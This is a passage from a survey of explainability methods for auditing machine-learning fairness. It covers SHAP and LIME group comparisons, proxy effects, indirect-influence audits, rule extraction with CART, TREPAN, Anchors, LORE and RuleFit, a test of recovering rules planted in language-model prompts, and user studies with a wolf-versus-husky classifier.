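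The race results show that a score of zero can accompany a large disparity. In California, the SHAP difference for race between White and Black people was 0, while the gap in favourable decisions was 0.137. On Adult, the SHAP difference was −0.092, which suggests that race helped Black people, although White people received favourable decisions more often. One possible reason is that the LIME and SHAP averages covered only favourable decisions, so they left out anyone the model turned down because of their race or sex.

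Papanikou and colleagues conclude that unequal contributions tend to accompany unequal decisions. They found similar results with XGBoost models and on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will be rearrested. However, every original model had significant gaps in favourable decisions by both sex and race, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate, which is how often contributions are unequal when decisions are equal.

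### How proxies take over

A linear model shows why the score for sex and the gap can be so different. Suppose the output is bA + cM, where A is 1 for men and M is 1 for married people. If SHAP fills in missing features from other people's records, the average score for sex differs between men and women by exactly b. The gap in average output is

b + c × (share of men who are married − share of women who are married)

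If a linear model has coefficients b = 0.02 for sex and c = 0.5 for being married, and 60% of men but 30% of women are married, the average SHAP value for sex differs by 0.02 between men and women, while the average prediction differs by 0.17. The remaining 0.15 comes through marriage, so the score for sex does not include it.

If the developer removes A and refits the model by least squares, M's coefficient changes to capture part of A's effect. The gap then falls by b(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between sex and marriage. This fall is close to b, the SHAP difference, when the proxy is weak, and close to zero when the proxy is nearly perfect. This gives some reason to expect the SHAP difference to track the fall in the gap. In all three datasets, the fall was smaller than the SHAP difference, as the formula implies.

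The fit is loose, though. Adult has strong proxies, so its fall should have been well below its SHAP difference, but the two were almost equal. The fall on Adult is also about as large as the gap's standard error (roughly 0.01), so its exact value means little. LIME also varies sex separately from the other features, so there is no similar reason to expect its scores to follow the total gap, and their match may be a coincidence.

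When Papanikou and colleagues removed sex from Adult, the SHAP scores of marital status and "relationship" rose. Both columns correlate strongly with sex, and the values of "relationship" include "husband" and "wife". In the two newer datasets, sex correlated mainly with occupation, and removing it narrowed the gap much more than in Adult. In California, the gap in true-positive rates fell from 0.040 to 0.001, but a gap of 0.064 in favourable decisions remained. Accuracy fell by one to three percentage points across the datasets.

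In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) retrained a model on the Adult dataset until sex had no effect on its output. The retrained model still made the same prediction as the original for more than 98% of the test data, and the gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. An auditor who looked only at the attribution score for sex would have seen a large improvement.

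They also found the opposite case, in which a large contribution from sex helped make the decisions equal. When they corrected a model to bring it close to demographic parity, it used sex and relationship to offset the effects of marital status and other features almost exactly. An auditor who required a score of zero for sex would have undone the correction.

Begley and colleagues suggest explaining the gap itself. They compute Shapley values as usual, but define the value of a set of features S as

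v(S) = average output for group A − average output for group B

where people keep their own values only for the features in S, and the rest come from randomly chosen people. With no features the difference is 0, and with all of them it is the full gap, so the scores add up to the gap. In the linear example, sex gets 0.02 and marriage 0.15. Developers can build models whose ordinary explanations look innocent, but they cannot shrink this total without actually reducing the disparity.

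Each feature's share of a group disparity is less certain than the total disparity. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) calculate each feature's contribution separately for men and women, then subtract one from the other. The separate contributions show whether a feature helps both groups, but men more, or helps men and harms women. Reducing the weight of the first kind of feature lowers both groups' acceptance rates, while reducing the weight of the second raises women's.

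On the same census data, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues found with most of their five variants that age and working hours penalised women and that marital status penalised men. Begley and colleagues had found that marital status was a major cause of the gap against women, so a lender deciding whether to stop using it would get opposite advice from the two studies. Part of the disagreement may arise because Begley and colleagues fill in missing features from other people's records, whereas Amri-Jouidel and colleagues drop them.

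### When scores do guarantee equal decisions

*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a linear model with independent features, the protected attribute's SHAP values are all zero exactly when the model's output is independent of the group. The proof does not extend to dependent features, even with conditional SHAP, although conditional SHAP can reveal disparities that work through proxies.

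The paper's counterexample uses a feature x1 that is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. People with −1 or 1 belong to one group and people with −2 or 2 to the other, and the model's output is x1. The average output is 0 in both groups, so group membership gets a conditional SHAP score of 0 for everyone. But if a lender grants loans to people whose output is above 1.5, half of the second group gets a loan and nobody in the first group does. Applying conditional SHAP to the yes-or-no decision instead of the numerical output would reveal the disparity.

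A stronger test compares the joint distribution of all the features' scores between groups. SHAP values and a constant add up to the output, so if the joint distribution is the same in both groups, the distribution of outputs must be too. Comparing features one at a time can miss a difference in outputs. Suppose two features each score +1 or −1 equally often in both groups, but their scores always match in group A and always differ in group B. If the constant is 0, the outputs are ±2 in group A and 0 in group B.

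Mougan and colleagues train a second classifier to predict a person's group from the SHAP values of the other features. If its AUC is no better than 0.5, the test has found no difference in how the model uses those features for the two groups. It is stricter than demographic parity. For example, if one group gains two points for income and loses two for debt, while the other does the reverse, their totals match but the classifier can still distinguish the groups.

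Such cancellation may also matter in trained models. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) trained medical image classifiers with a penalty on group differences in feature contributions, in addition to a penalty on unequal error rates. On both datasets, this improved the trade-offs between accuracy and fairness and reduced cancellation. But a difference in contributions is not necessarily unfair. If one group earns less, even a model that uses only income will fail Mougan and colleagues' test.

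### Averaging scores within a group

LIME and SHAP explain one person's prediction at a time, so an auditor has to combine many explanations to compare groups. Suppose sex scores +0.07 for every man and −0.07 for every woman. The average absolute score is 0.07 for both groups, which looks like equal treatment, but the signed averages differ by 0.14 and show which group benefits. Papanikou and colleagues found that LIME gave sex almost the same average absolute score for men and women in the Adult dataset, although sex mostly counted against women.

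Averaging signed scores can also hide a bias when positive and negative scores cancel out, as they did for identity words in comments. Plotting the individual scores for each group avoids both problems.

Counterfactuals need a different summary, such as the "burden", the average distance between people and their counterfactuals. Among people in Adult with an unfavourable decision, the burden was 3.91 for men and 5.11 for women, so women had to change more to get a favourable one. Papanikou and colleagues describe the burden as consistently larger for women, but their results show a larger burden for men (3.62, compared with 3.20 for women) among people in Louisiana whom the model had wrongly classified as low earners. The burden also depends on how the auditor scales the features, for example how many years of age count as much as a change of occupation.

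### Indirect influence

The methods described so far score the columns a model uses and leave the auditor to work out which are proxies. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) try to measure the combined effect of an attribute and all its proxies. They alter the other columns as little as possible so that none of them reveals the attribute, then run the unchanged model on the altered data.

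For a numerical column such as income, the procedure matches people across groups by their rank within their own group. If the median income is $40,000 in group A and $30,000 in group B, it changes both to $35,000, and it adjusts incomes at every other rank the same way. Income then has the same distribution in both groups but still separates high earners from low earners within each. Because the procedure treats one column at a time, a combination of columns may still reveal the group.

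The method was tested on synthetic data in which column B was twice column A, with a decision tree that used only A. The table compares the method with a direct audit that randomises one column at a time. Each score is the share of predictions that stayed the same, so a lower score means more influence.

| Feature | Direct audit | Indirect audit |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, column A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
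| Synthetic data, column B | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Adult, sex | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Adult, race | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Adult, relationship | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Adult, survey weight | 0.99 | 0.83 |

The synthetic result is convincing because the indirect audit gave B almost the same influence as A. The tree never used B, but B contains the same information as A. On Adult, the direct audit found no influence for sex, while the indirect audit changed 13% of predictions.

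That 13% is harder to interpret, because obscuring the survey weight changed 17%. The survey weight is the number of people a census record represents, and the other columns barely predict it. Some of the effect may therefore come from altering many columns at once, regardless of what information they contain about sex. A control that obscures a random attribute of the same type would show how much.

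Like conditional Shapley values, the method gives credit to features the model does not use, so it is better suited to finding group disparities than to finding which features the model relies on. It also alters legitimate features. If men and women work different hours, obscuring the sex feature also alters their recorded hours, and the result does not show whether the model's use of hours is fair.

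### Explanations that work better for one group

Comparing average scores between groups also assumes that the explanations are equally good for both. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied when this assumption fails for LIME. They simulated 20,000 people in two groups and compared LIME's fidelity, or how often it agrees with the original model, between the groups.

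The study varied four properties of the data. Reducing one group's share of the training data and omitting a relevant feature each produced a difference of at most 1.6 percentage points. Removing part of one group's range of values from the training data raised the difference to about 4.5 points. The largest difference, 27.6 points, came from what the study calls concept shift, in which the same feature predicts the outcome differently in the two groups.

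The 27.6-point difference occurred in a neural network that did not receive the group as an input. When the network did receive it, the difference was 5.9 points. The other features largely revealed the group in this simulation, so the first network probably learned a sharply curved function of them, which LIME's linear formula could not approximate. Deleting a protected attribute can therefore make a model harder to explain for one group. For a logistic regression, which cannot learn such a curve, the difference never exceeded 0.6 points under concept shift.

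The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) attributes worse explanations for minorities to the sparse data around them. The simulations only partly support this, because a group's share of the data affected explanation quality much less than gaps in its range or a different relation to the outcome.

Results on Adult also differed from the simulations. In the concept-shift test, removing sex from a neural network's inputs slightly reduced the fidelity difference, from 7.8 to 6.7 points. Men's income was harder to predict, so the group with worse explanations need not be the one that gets fewer favourable decisions. The study covered only LIME, and other methods may behave differently. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) compared several methods and found that the result also depends on how quality is measured. The consistency of explanations differed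 significantly between groups only for LIME with a logistic regression on German credit data.

### A benchmark with no overall winner

The correct attribution scores for real tables are unknown, so *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) uses three synthetic tables, each with 20 features, of which only five or six determine the label. The label depends on a weighted sum in the first table, on curved functions such as sin(x0) + x1² in the second, and on products of features in the third. Katakam trained neural networks on these tables and compared four common attribution methods with a new one, AGOP-IxG.

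AGOP-IxG is a version of gradient × input that filters the gradient. It first averages the products of the gradients over the n training examples:

M = (1/n) Σ gi giᵀ

The method keeps only the main directions of this matrix, those in which the model's output consistently varies. It multiplies a new person's gradient by the reduced matrix, then multiplies each entry of the product by the feature's distance from its mean. The table shows the share of the truly most important features that each method ranked at the top, and the share of its attribution that went to irrelevant features.

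| Method | Top features found: sum | Curved | Products | Attribution to irrelevant features: sum | Curved | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.895 | 0.514 | 0.521 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 0.915 | 0.423 | 0.367 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.801 | 0.515 | 0.478 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.685 | 0.441 | 0.463 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.643 | 0.440 | 0.467 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

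LIME found more of the top features than the other methods when the label depended on a weighted sum, but it did worst on the other two tables. SHAP and AGOP-IxG nearly tied on the curved functions. AGOP-IxG gave the least weight to irrelevant features on all three tables, which would mean fewer false alarms about a protected attribute that doesn't affect the label.

However, Katakam derived the correct scores from the formula that generated the labels, not from the trained network. The networks were right on all their training examples but on only about 85% of new ones in the two harder tables. Katakam attributes the errors to random noise in the labels, but a network that memorises noisy labels may well use irrelevant features to do so. An attribution method that correctly showed the network using those features would still score lower.

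AGOP-IxG has two further drawbacks for finding bias. Like saliency maps, it reports the size of each score but not its sign. Its filter favours patterns common across the training data, so it might suppress a feature that matters only for a small minority.

On real data, Katakam replaced each method's top-ranked features with their averages, retrained the network and measured how much its accuracy fell. AGOP-IxG ranked last of the five methods on Adult and third on a dataset of credit-card defaults, where LIME ranked first, but the differences were tiny. On Adult, accuracy rose slightly after the first replacements with every method except LIME, perhaps because the retrained network switched to correlated features.

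In a larger study, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested tools from seven companies and several open-source tools on the same lending models, which were trained on real US credit-bureau data from 2009 to 2017. Some tools identified useful information about disparities between groups, but again none performed best on every task.

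## Rule extraction, and how it compares with attribution

An attribution score can show that a model uses an applicant's group, but not how the model combines group with other features. A rule can show this, such as "refuse everyone in group B, whatever their income". Rule-extraction methods fit a surrogate made of such rules to the model's outputs. The same algorithm fitted to the original labels would describe the dataset instead, so readers need to know whether the rules were fitted to the model's outputs or to the labels.

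### Trees that imitate a whole model

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests. Each path from the top to an end point, called a leaf, is a rule. CART, a standard algorithm for building trees, extracts rules in five steps:

1. Run the complex model on a sample of cases and record its decisions.
2. Try every feature and threshold as a way of splitting the cases in two, and calculate how mixed the decisions are in each part. If the model approves a share p of a part, its Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when all decisions are the same and 0.5 when half are approvals.
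3. Choose the split with the lowest average impurity, weighting each part by its size.
4. Repeat within each part until the tree reaches a limit on its depth or number of leaves.
5. Give each leaf the decision that most of its cases received.

Suppose a lender's model approves only high-income applicants from group A. Of 100 applicants, 60 are in group A and 40 in group B, and 40% of each group have a high income.

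| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 24, all approved | 16, all refused |
| Low income | 36, all refused | 24, all refused |

The model approves 60% of the 40 people with a high income, which gives an impurity of 0.48, and nobody with a low income, which gives 0. Splitting on income therefore gives a weighted average impurity of 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.192. Splitting on group gives 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.288, so CART splits on income first.

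A tree that stops after splitting on income approves everyone with a high income. Its fidelity is 84%, but it does not use group, although the model refuses every applicant from group B. The tree approves 40% of each group, so its demographic parity gap is 0, while the model's is 0.40. Adding a level that splits the high-income applicants by group reproduces the model exactly.

Calculating fidelity separately for each group would expose the problem even without the extra level, because the one-split tree matches the model for everyone in group A but only 60% of group B. Overall fidelity is least informative when the group is small. If only 5 of the 100 applicants were in group B, and 2 of them had a high income, the one-split tree would have a fidelity of 98%. A deeper tree might not help, because developers often forbid splits that leave only a few cases in a leaf.

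SHAP also ranks income first in this example but does not drop group. With all 100 applicants as the reference, the average absolute score is 0.288 for income and 0.192 for group. Each score equals the impurity left after a split on the other feature, because that impurity is due to the feature being scored. For a refused applicant from group B with a high income, SHAP gives group −0.42 and income +0.18. The scores show the reliance on group that the short tree omits, but the two-level tree shows more clearly that a high income helps only people in group A.

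Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, which builds its tree by querying a trained neural network. An ordinary tree runs short of cases as it branches, since every split divides the sample. TREPAN makes up further cases that satisfy the conditions on a branch and runs the network on them before it chooses the next split. It first extends the leaf with the highest value of

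(share of cases that reach the leaf) × (1 − fidelity in the leaf)

After the income split, this product is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the high-income leaf and 0 for the other, so TREPAN would expand the high-income leaf next. TREPAN can also use tests such as "at least three of these five conditions", which suit a model that relies on several weak proxies.

CART's tests each compare one feature with one threshold, so its rules are compact only if the model also decides by comparing single features with thresholds. Suppose income and debt are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a model approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt. A tree that cuts income into five equal bands, each with its own debt limit, reaches 95% fidelity with 10 leaves. With 25 bands, it reaches 99% with 50 leaves. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti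 and colleagues, 2018) proposes richer rule languages that allow conditions on several features at once, such as a limit on the sum of two balances. Such a language could express "income greater than debt" as a single rule, but the search for rules becomes harder as the language grows.

Extraction also assumes that the sample resembles the people the model will score. If the lender runs CART on a sample of only group A, CART cannot split on group, and the one-split tree has a fidelity of 100%.

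### Gender bias planted in loan data

The problem with short trees also occurred in an experiment with real loan applications. In *Unmasking the Shadows*, Sabbatini and Calegari (2024) used 394 applications from men and 86 from women. Lenders had approved 54 of the women's applications. They changed 15, 30 or 45 of these approvals to refusals and trained a random forest on each version. They then extracted rules, which they call symbolic knowledge extraction, with CART, GridEx and CReEPy. They limited CART to two levels. GridEx divides each feature's range into equal parts and describes the resulting boxes, while CReEPy finds clusters of similar cases and draws a box around each.

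| Women's approvals changed | Women refused in the data | Women refused by the forest | Men refused by the forest | Gender in the extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 of 86 | 14 of 86 | 61 of 394 | No |
| 28% | 47 of 86 | 28 of 86 | 58 of 394 | No |
| 56% | 62 of 86 | 81 of 86 | 58 of 394 | Yes, all three algorithms |
| 83% | 77 of 86 | 85 of 86 | 59 of 394 | Yes, all three algorithms |

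When the bias was strong, the rules were clear. At 56%, CART's rules were to refuse anyone with a bad credit history, refuse women, and approve everyone else. At 28%, the forest refused twice as many women as before and slightly fewer men, but all three algorithms produced rules based only on credit history.

Sabbatini and Calegari count the 28% result as a success because they consider that forest fair. They measure fairness by disparate impact, the women's approval rate divided by the men's, with 0.8 as the threshold. The forest's value was 0.79, so it seems more accurate to call the result a miss, although nobody switched the women's recorded gender to confirm that the forest relied on it.

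The fidelity at 28% was reportedly 99%. But only 14 of the 86 women had a bad credit history, so a rule based on credit history disagrees with the forest about at least 14 women. Its fidelity therefore can't exceed 97% on all 480 applications, or 84% for women. The 99% was presumably measured on a small test set.

The table also shows that the forest refused fewer women than were refused in the skewed data at 28%, and more at 56%. Rules extracted from the forest would therefore have been a poor guide to how many approvals the researchers had changed.

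An extracted tree can also exaggerate a bias. Sabbatini (2025), in *A Fairness-Oriented Visual Extension for the PSyKE Platform*, trained a nearest-neighbour model on the Adult income data, which predicts a person's income from the 150 most similar people. Disparate impact was 0.358 in the data, 0.066 in the model's predictions and 0 in those of a tree extracted from the model. The model predicted a high income for a few women, but the tree predicted a high income for no women and for every man with enough education. The tree's fidelity to the model was 91%.

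Sabbatini's software shows what share of each group satisfies each rule. On Adult, the rule that predicted a high income covered 25% of men and no women. The check depends on the quality of the rules. In the lender's example, the rule "approve people with a high income" covers 40% of both groups and would look fair. Sabbatini notes that equal coverage does not prove fairness, but also claims that unequal coverage always indicates bias. That claim is too strong, because a rule about income alone covers unequal shares of two groups whenever one of them earns less.

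### Rules for a single decision

Pedreschi and colleagues argue that rules for a whole model are often either too simple to be accurate or too complex to read. Local methods avoid this by describing only the model's behaviour around one case. They rely on the boundary between approval and refusal being simple there, even if it is complicated overall. Pedreschi and colleagues reason that a model with complex boundaries around every case has probably memorised its training data and would not work well on new cases. An auditor can't assume that the boundary around a case is simple, since memorised quirks are among the faults an audit is meant to find.

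Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a rule that is sufficient for the decision, so that changing the other features hardly ever changes the outcome. Two quantities describe a candidate rule R for a case x, where f is the model and z is a randomly altered case:

- Precision: P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies R)
- Coverage: P(z satisfies R)

Anchors starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It runs the model on altered cases to estimate the precision of each candidate rule, and uses most of these runs on the most promising candidates. It looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is above a chosen threshold, such as 95%.

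In the lender's example, the result depends on which applicant the auditor picks.

| Applicant | Rule with the highest coverage | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, high income, refused | Group B | 100% | 40% |
| Group B, low income, refused | Low income | 100% | 60% |
| Group A, high income, approved | High income and group A | 100% | 24% |

For the refused applicant with a low income, "group B" would also be a sufficient rule, but it covers fewer people, so Anchors returns "low income" and the bias stays hidden. As with attribution, bias is easiest to detect in applicants whose other features favour approval. The Alan Turing Institute lists further limits of Anchors, including that it has to divide continuous features into bands and may find no rule if the required precision is too high. A band such as "income from $30,000 to $50,000" can hide a cut-off within that range.

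LORE, from Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, also reports what would have to change for the opposite decision:

1. Start with many copies of the case x and alter them over ten generations, by swapping features between copies and replacing some values at random. After each generation, keep the copies that best fit the search.
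2. Do this once for cases with the same decision as x and once for cases with the opposite decision, to get about 1,000 cases in equal halves. For the same decision, the score of a candidate z is I[f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x], where d is a distance between 0 and 1 and I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.
3. Fit a decision tree to the model's decisions on these cases.
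4. Read off the path that x follows. This is the rule for the decision.
5. Among the paths to the opposite decision, report those with the fewest conditions that x fails to meet.

Guidotti and colleagues illustrate the last two steps with a 22-year-old clerk who has an income of 800. The tree predicts a loan refusal for clerks aged 25 or under with an income of 900 or less. Two paths to approval each require one change, either an income above 900 or a different job. LORE leaves out two other paths because they each require two changes.

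These alternatives can reveal a bias that the rule itself does not show. For the low-income applicant from group B, the rule may be "low income, so refuse", but the applicant would be approved only with both a high income and membership of group A. Guidotti and colleagues give a similar example for the COMPAS risk score, which American courts use. The rule for a high-risk label includes "African-American", and one way to reverse the label is to change the race to "Native American".

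LORE, which builds a separate tree for each case, matches the model's decisions modestly more often than a single tree for all cases, but it needs a new search for every case. On German credit data, LORE agreed with the model on the applicant being explained 92.5% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the single tree. On COMPAS data, the figures were 94.2% and 90.2%. LORE's trees were also much shallower on COMPAS, with an average depth of 4.7 instead of 12. The difference in average fidelity on German credit data was larger, with F1 scores of 0.988 for LORE and 0.571 for the single tree, but these scores are not really comparable because each LORE tree only has to match the model on the artificial cases from which it was built.

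### Comparing a model with real outcomes

TREPAN, Anchors and LORE need to run the model on new cases, which an outside auditor often can't do. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) needs only a table of people with their risk scores and later outcomes. It fits two transparent models to this table, a mimic model that predicts the scores and an outcome model that predicts the real outcomes. Differences between the two help show where the scoring model departs from what the data support.

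Both are additive models of the form

g(y) = h0 + Σ hi(xi) + Σ hij(xi, xj)

where each hi is a curve for one feature, each hij describes how a pair of features acts together, and g puts the output on a suitable scale. Unlike two decision trees, two such models are easy to compare, because an auditor can subtract one curve from the other. If the score is not on the same scale as the outcomes, the researchers first adjust it. They also calculate confidence intervals, so that they don't mistake noise for a difference.

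They checked the method on two scores whose inputs were known. One was a formula for whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon, which gives 3 points for a suspicious object and 1 each for two other circumstances. The mimic model recovered those weights and gave all other features 0. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police said it used 8 of the 16 features in the data, and the mimic model gave weight only to those 8. The unused features included race and sex. The outcome model gave weight to the unused features, so they contained information that the score ignored. A single model fitted to the outcomes would have wrongly suggested that the score used them.

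In LendingClub data from 2007–2011, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008 than in later years. The effect was much weaker in LendingClub's own risk ratings, perhaps because the company was slow to update them during the housing crisis.

For COMPAS, the mimic and outcome models agreed closely on the effect of previous offences. But the mimic model gave African Americans a higher risk than the outcomes justified, and white people a lower one. It also overstated the risk for women and understated it for men. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes may themselves reflect past discrimination. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the outcome model includes that bias and the comparison understates the unfairness of the score.

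COMPAS was also hard to imitate. On its scale from 1 to 10, the mimic model's typical error was about 2 points, and a random forest did no better. If the table lacked a feature that affects both the score and the outcome, the two models should make their largest errors on the same people, so the researchers checked whether the errors were correlated. The correlation was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. Some of the apparent effect of race may therefore come from a feature that COMPAS uses but the table lacks.

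Tan and colleagues include race in the mimic model even if the scoring model never received it. They argue that a flat curve for race would show that the score is not racially biased. This holds only when comparing people who are alike in all the other features. If the score penalises a postcode that is also in the table, the mimic model can assign the whole penalty to postcode and leave the curve for race flat, even though the score still puts one group at a disadvantage.

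### RuleFit

RuleFit combines many short rules into a weighted sum. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, designed it to make predictions from data, with an accuracy close to that of the best methods of the time. To use it for extraction, an analyst fits it to a model's outputs v:

1. Build many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.
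2. Turn every node except the top one into a rule. According to *TMVA*, the manual of a data-analysis toolkit that includes RuleFit, a rule equals 1 if a case meets all the conditions on the way to its node and 0 otherwise.
3. Record in a matrix X which rules apply to which cases.
4. Choose weights w that minimise ½‖v − Xw‖² + α Σ|wj|. The second term, known as the lasso penalty, sets most weights to exactly 0, and a larger α leaves fewer rules.
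5. Rank the remaining rules by |wj| × √(sj(1 − sj)), where sj is the share of cases to which rule j applies.

In the lender's example, the rule "high income and group A" with a weight of 1 reproduces the model. But the ranking formula lowers the importance of rules about small groups. A rule that reverses the decision for 1% of applicants, with a weight of −1, has an importance of 0.10, the same as a rule that shifts the score by only 0.2 for half of all applicants. When two rules apply to nearly the same people, such as "group B" and "lives in Southside", the lasso penalty also tends to keep one and drop the other, so a missing rule about group is weak evidence that the model does not use group.

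### Rules planted in language models

*Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of rule extraction with attribution. Sovrano planted known rules in five older language models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters). These rules concern how a model explains a topic, not how it treats people, and Sovrano calls them "behaviours" because "bias" usually refers to fairness.

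RuleFit and SHAP work on tables of numbers, so Sovrano first turned text into numbers. Each model rated between 4,179 and 10,544 topics about climate, health and gender equality from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common, positive or interdisciplinary the topic is. It then wrote an explanation of each topic. Software measured each explanation's length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity, and a language model rated it for framing, information overload and oversimplification.

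A program planted the rules by adding an instruction to the prompt whenever a topic's ratings met a condition:

- One condition: if commonality is 4 or less, write one sentence, and otherwise write several paragraphs.
- Conditions combined with "and": if commonality is at most 2 and positivity at least 3, write several paragraphs. If positivity is at least 4, also describe the topic negatively.
- Non-convex condition: as before, but use convoluted language if the interdisciplinarity rating is 1, 3 or 5. These values are not next to each other, so no single range covers them without including 2 or 4.

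There are 14 rules to find in each model, one for each pairing of a condition with an output measure it should affect. The three types account for 3, 5 and 6 of these rules, respectively.

Sovrano also introduced RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to guide RuleFit. It averages the size of each feature's SHAP values over all topics, adds their standard deviation, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. When it builds trees, features with higher SHAP shares have a better chance of selection. It then changes the lasso penalty to

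α Σ |wj| / (ρj + ε)

where ρj is the average SHAP share of the features in rule j and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A rule whose features have an average share of 0.05 therefore faces about eight times the penalty of a rule with 0.4. Finally, RuleSHAP ranks rules by |wj| alone, so that rules about few topics are not at a disadvantage.

The main measure is the mean reciprocal rank at 1 (MRR@1), the share of planted rules for which the correct answer is first in the list. The table gives averages over the five models.

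| Method | Correct answer | One condition | Combined conditions | Non-convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Exact rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RuleFit | Exact rule | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| SHAP | Relevant feature | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| RuleSHAP | Exact rule | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

RuleSHAP put 40 of the 70 planted rules at the top of its list, and RuleFit put 22. RuleSHAP's best example is the length of GPT-4o's explanations, where its top rule was "commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3", exactly as planted. That rule had a weight of 2,006, compared with 111 for the next rule. RuleSHAP's average MRR@1 fell from 0.57 to 0.18 when SHAP was not used to choose features for the trees, but only to 0.47 without the modified penalty.

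SHAP's scores are not comparable with the others because SHAP had an easier task. It only had to rank a relevant feature first, while the other methods had to find the right features, thresholds and output measure. Picking one of the 11 features at random would succeed 9% of the time when one is relevant and 18% when two are. Even on this easier task, SHAP's top feature was irrelevant more than half the time. RuleSHAP still did better than SHAP alone, presumably because it uses the whole SHAP ranking, not just the top feature.

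Exact matching also penalizes the other methods heavily, because a rule with one unnecessary condition counts as a failure even if it applies to nearly the same topics. This probably lowers the scores of plain decision trees most, since each of their rules includes every condition on the way to a leaf. Sovrano therefore also measured how well the top rule picked out the topics that met the planted condition, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. The median correlation was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit, so the two methods were practically equal for an auditor who only needs to know roughly whom a rule affects.

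The comparison also depends on the output measures, because eight of the 14 planted rules involve a language model's ratings, which may be unreliable. On the other six, the average MRR@1 was 0.73 for RuleSHAP and 0.57 for RuleFit, a smaller gap than before. The three rules with one condition all use the same condition on commonality, so that column is weak evidence about single conditions in general. The non-convex column includes rules about length that carry over unchanged from the combined conditions, so it probably overstates how easy truly non-convex rules are to find.

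RuleSHAP extracted between 943 and 2,316 rules per model across the planted rules and output measures, only 12% fewer in total than RuleFit. An auditor would have to rely on the ranking to choose which rules to read. Reading past the top three rules helps little, because few additional planted rules appeared between fourth and tenth place.

A more basic limit is that the planted conditions use the same 11 ratings that the explanation methods receive. An auditor of a real model would first have to guess which properties matter, and no method could find a rule about a property that was not rated. Also, a separate program decided when to add the instruction, so the language models did not apply the conditions themselves. The experiment therefore tests whether a method can recover a condition from a table of ratings and noisy outputs, which is easier than finding a bias that a model learned in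 training.

The experiment also lacks a false-alarm rate. Sovrano applied RuleSHAP to the unmodified models, and for Llama 3.1 8B the effects it found had the same direction on new topics 97% of the time. That suggests the patterns are stable, but nobody knows the true rules of an unmodified model. The unmodified GPT-4o already tended to give longer explanations for common topics, which is also what the simplest planted rule produces. Counting how often RuleSHAP ranks each of the planted rules first for an unmodified model would show how many of the hits could have occurred without planting.

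## Whether people find bias with the help of explanations

A correct heatmap or rule is only useful if readers draw the right conclusion about the model from it. To test this when they introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

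Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

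| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but no group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, or become suspicious because someone repeated the question. The students also didn't judge a reliable classifier, so the explanations might have lowered trust in any model.

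### A larger test with wolves and huskies

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 242 people recruited online, and gave each group a different explanation or none. It asked people to predict the classifier's answers instead of asking about trust. Participants studied three sets of five photographs with the classifier's answers. After each set, they predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs, this time without explanations. The classifier was wrong about half of the photographs, so being able to recognise a wolf did not help.

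| Shown with the photographs | Correct predictions after the third set |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 62.9% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 61.4% |
| Gradient × input | 67.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% |
| Gradient | 73.3% |
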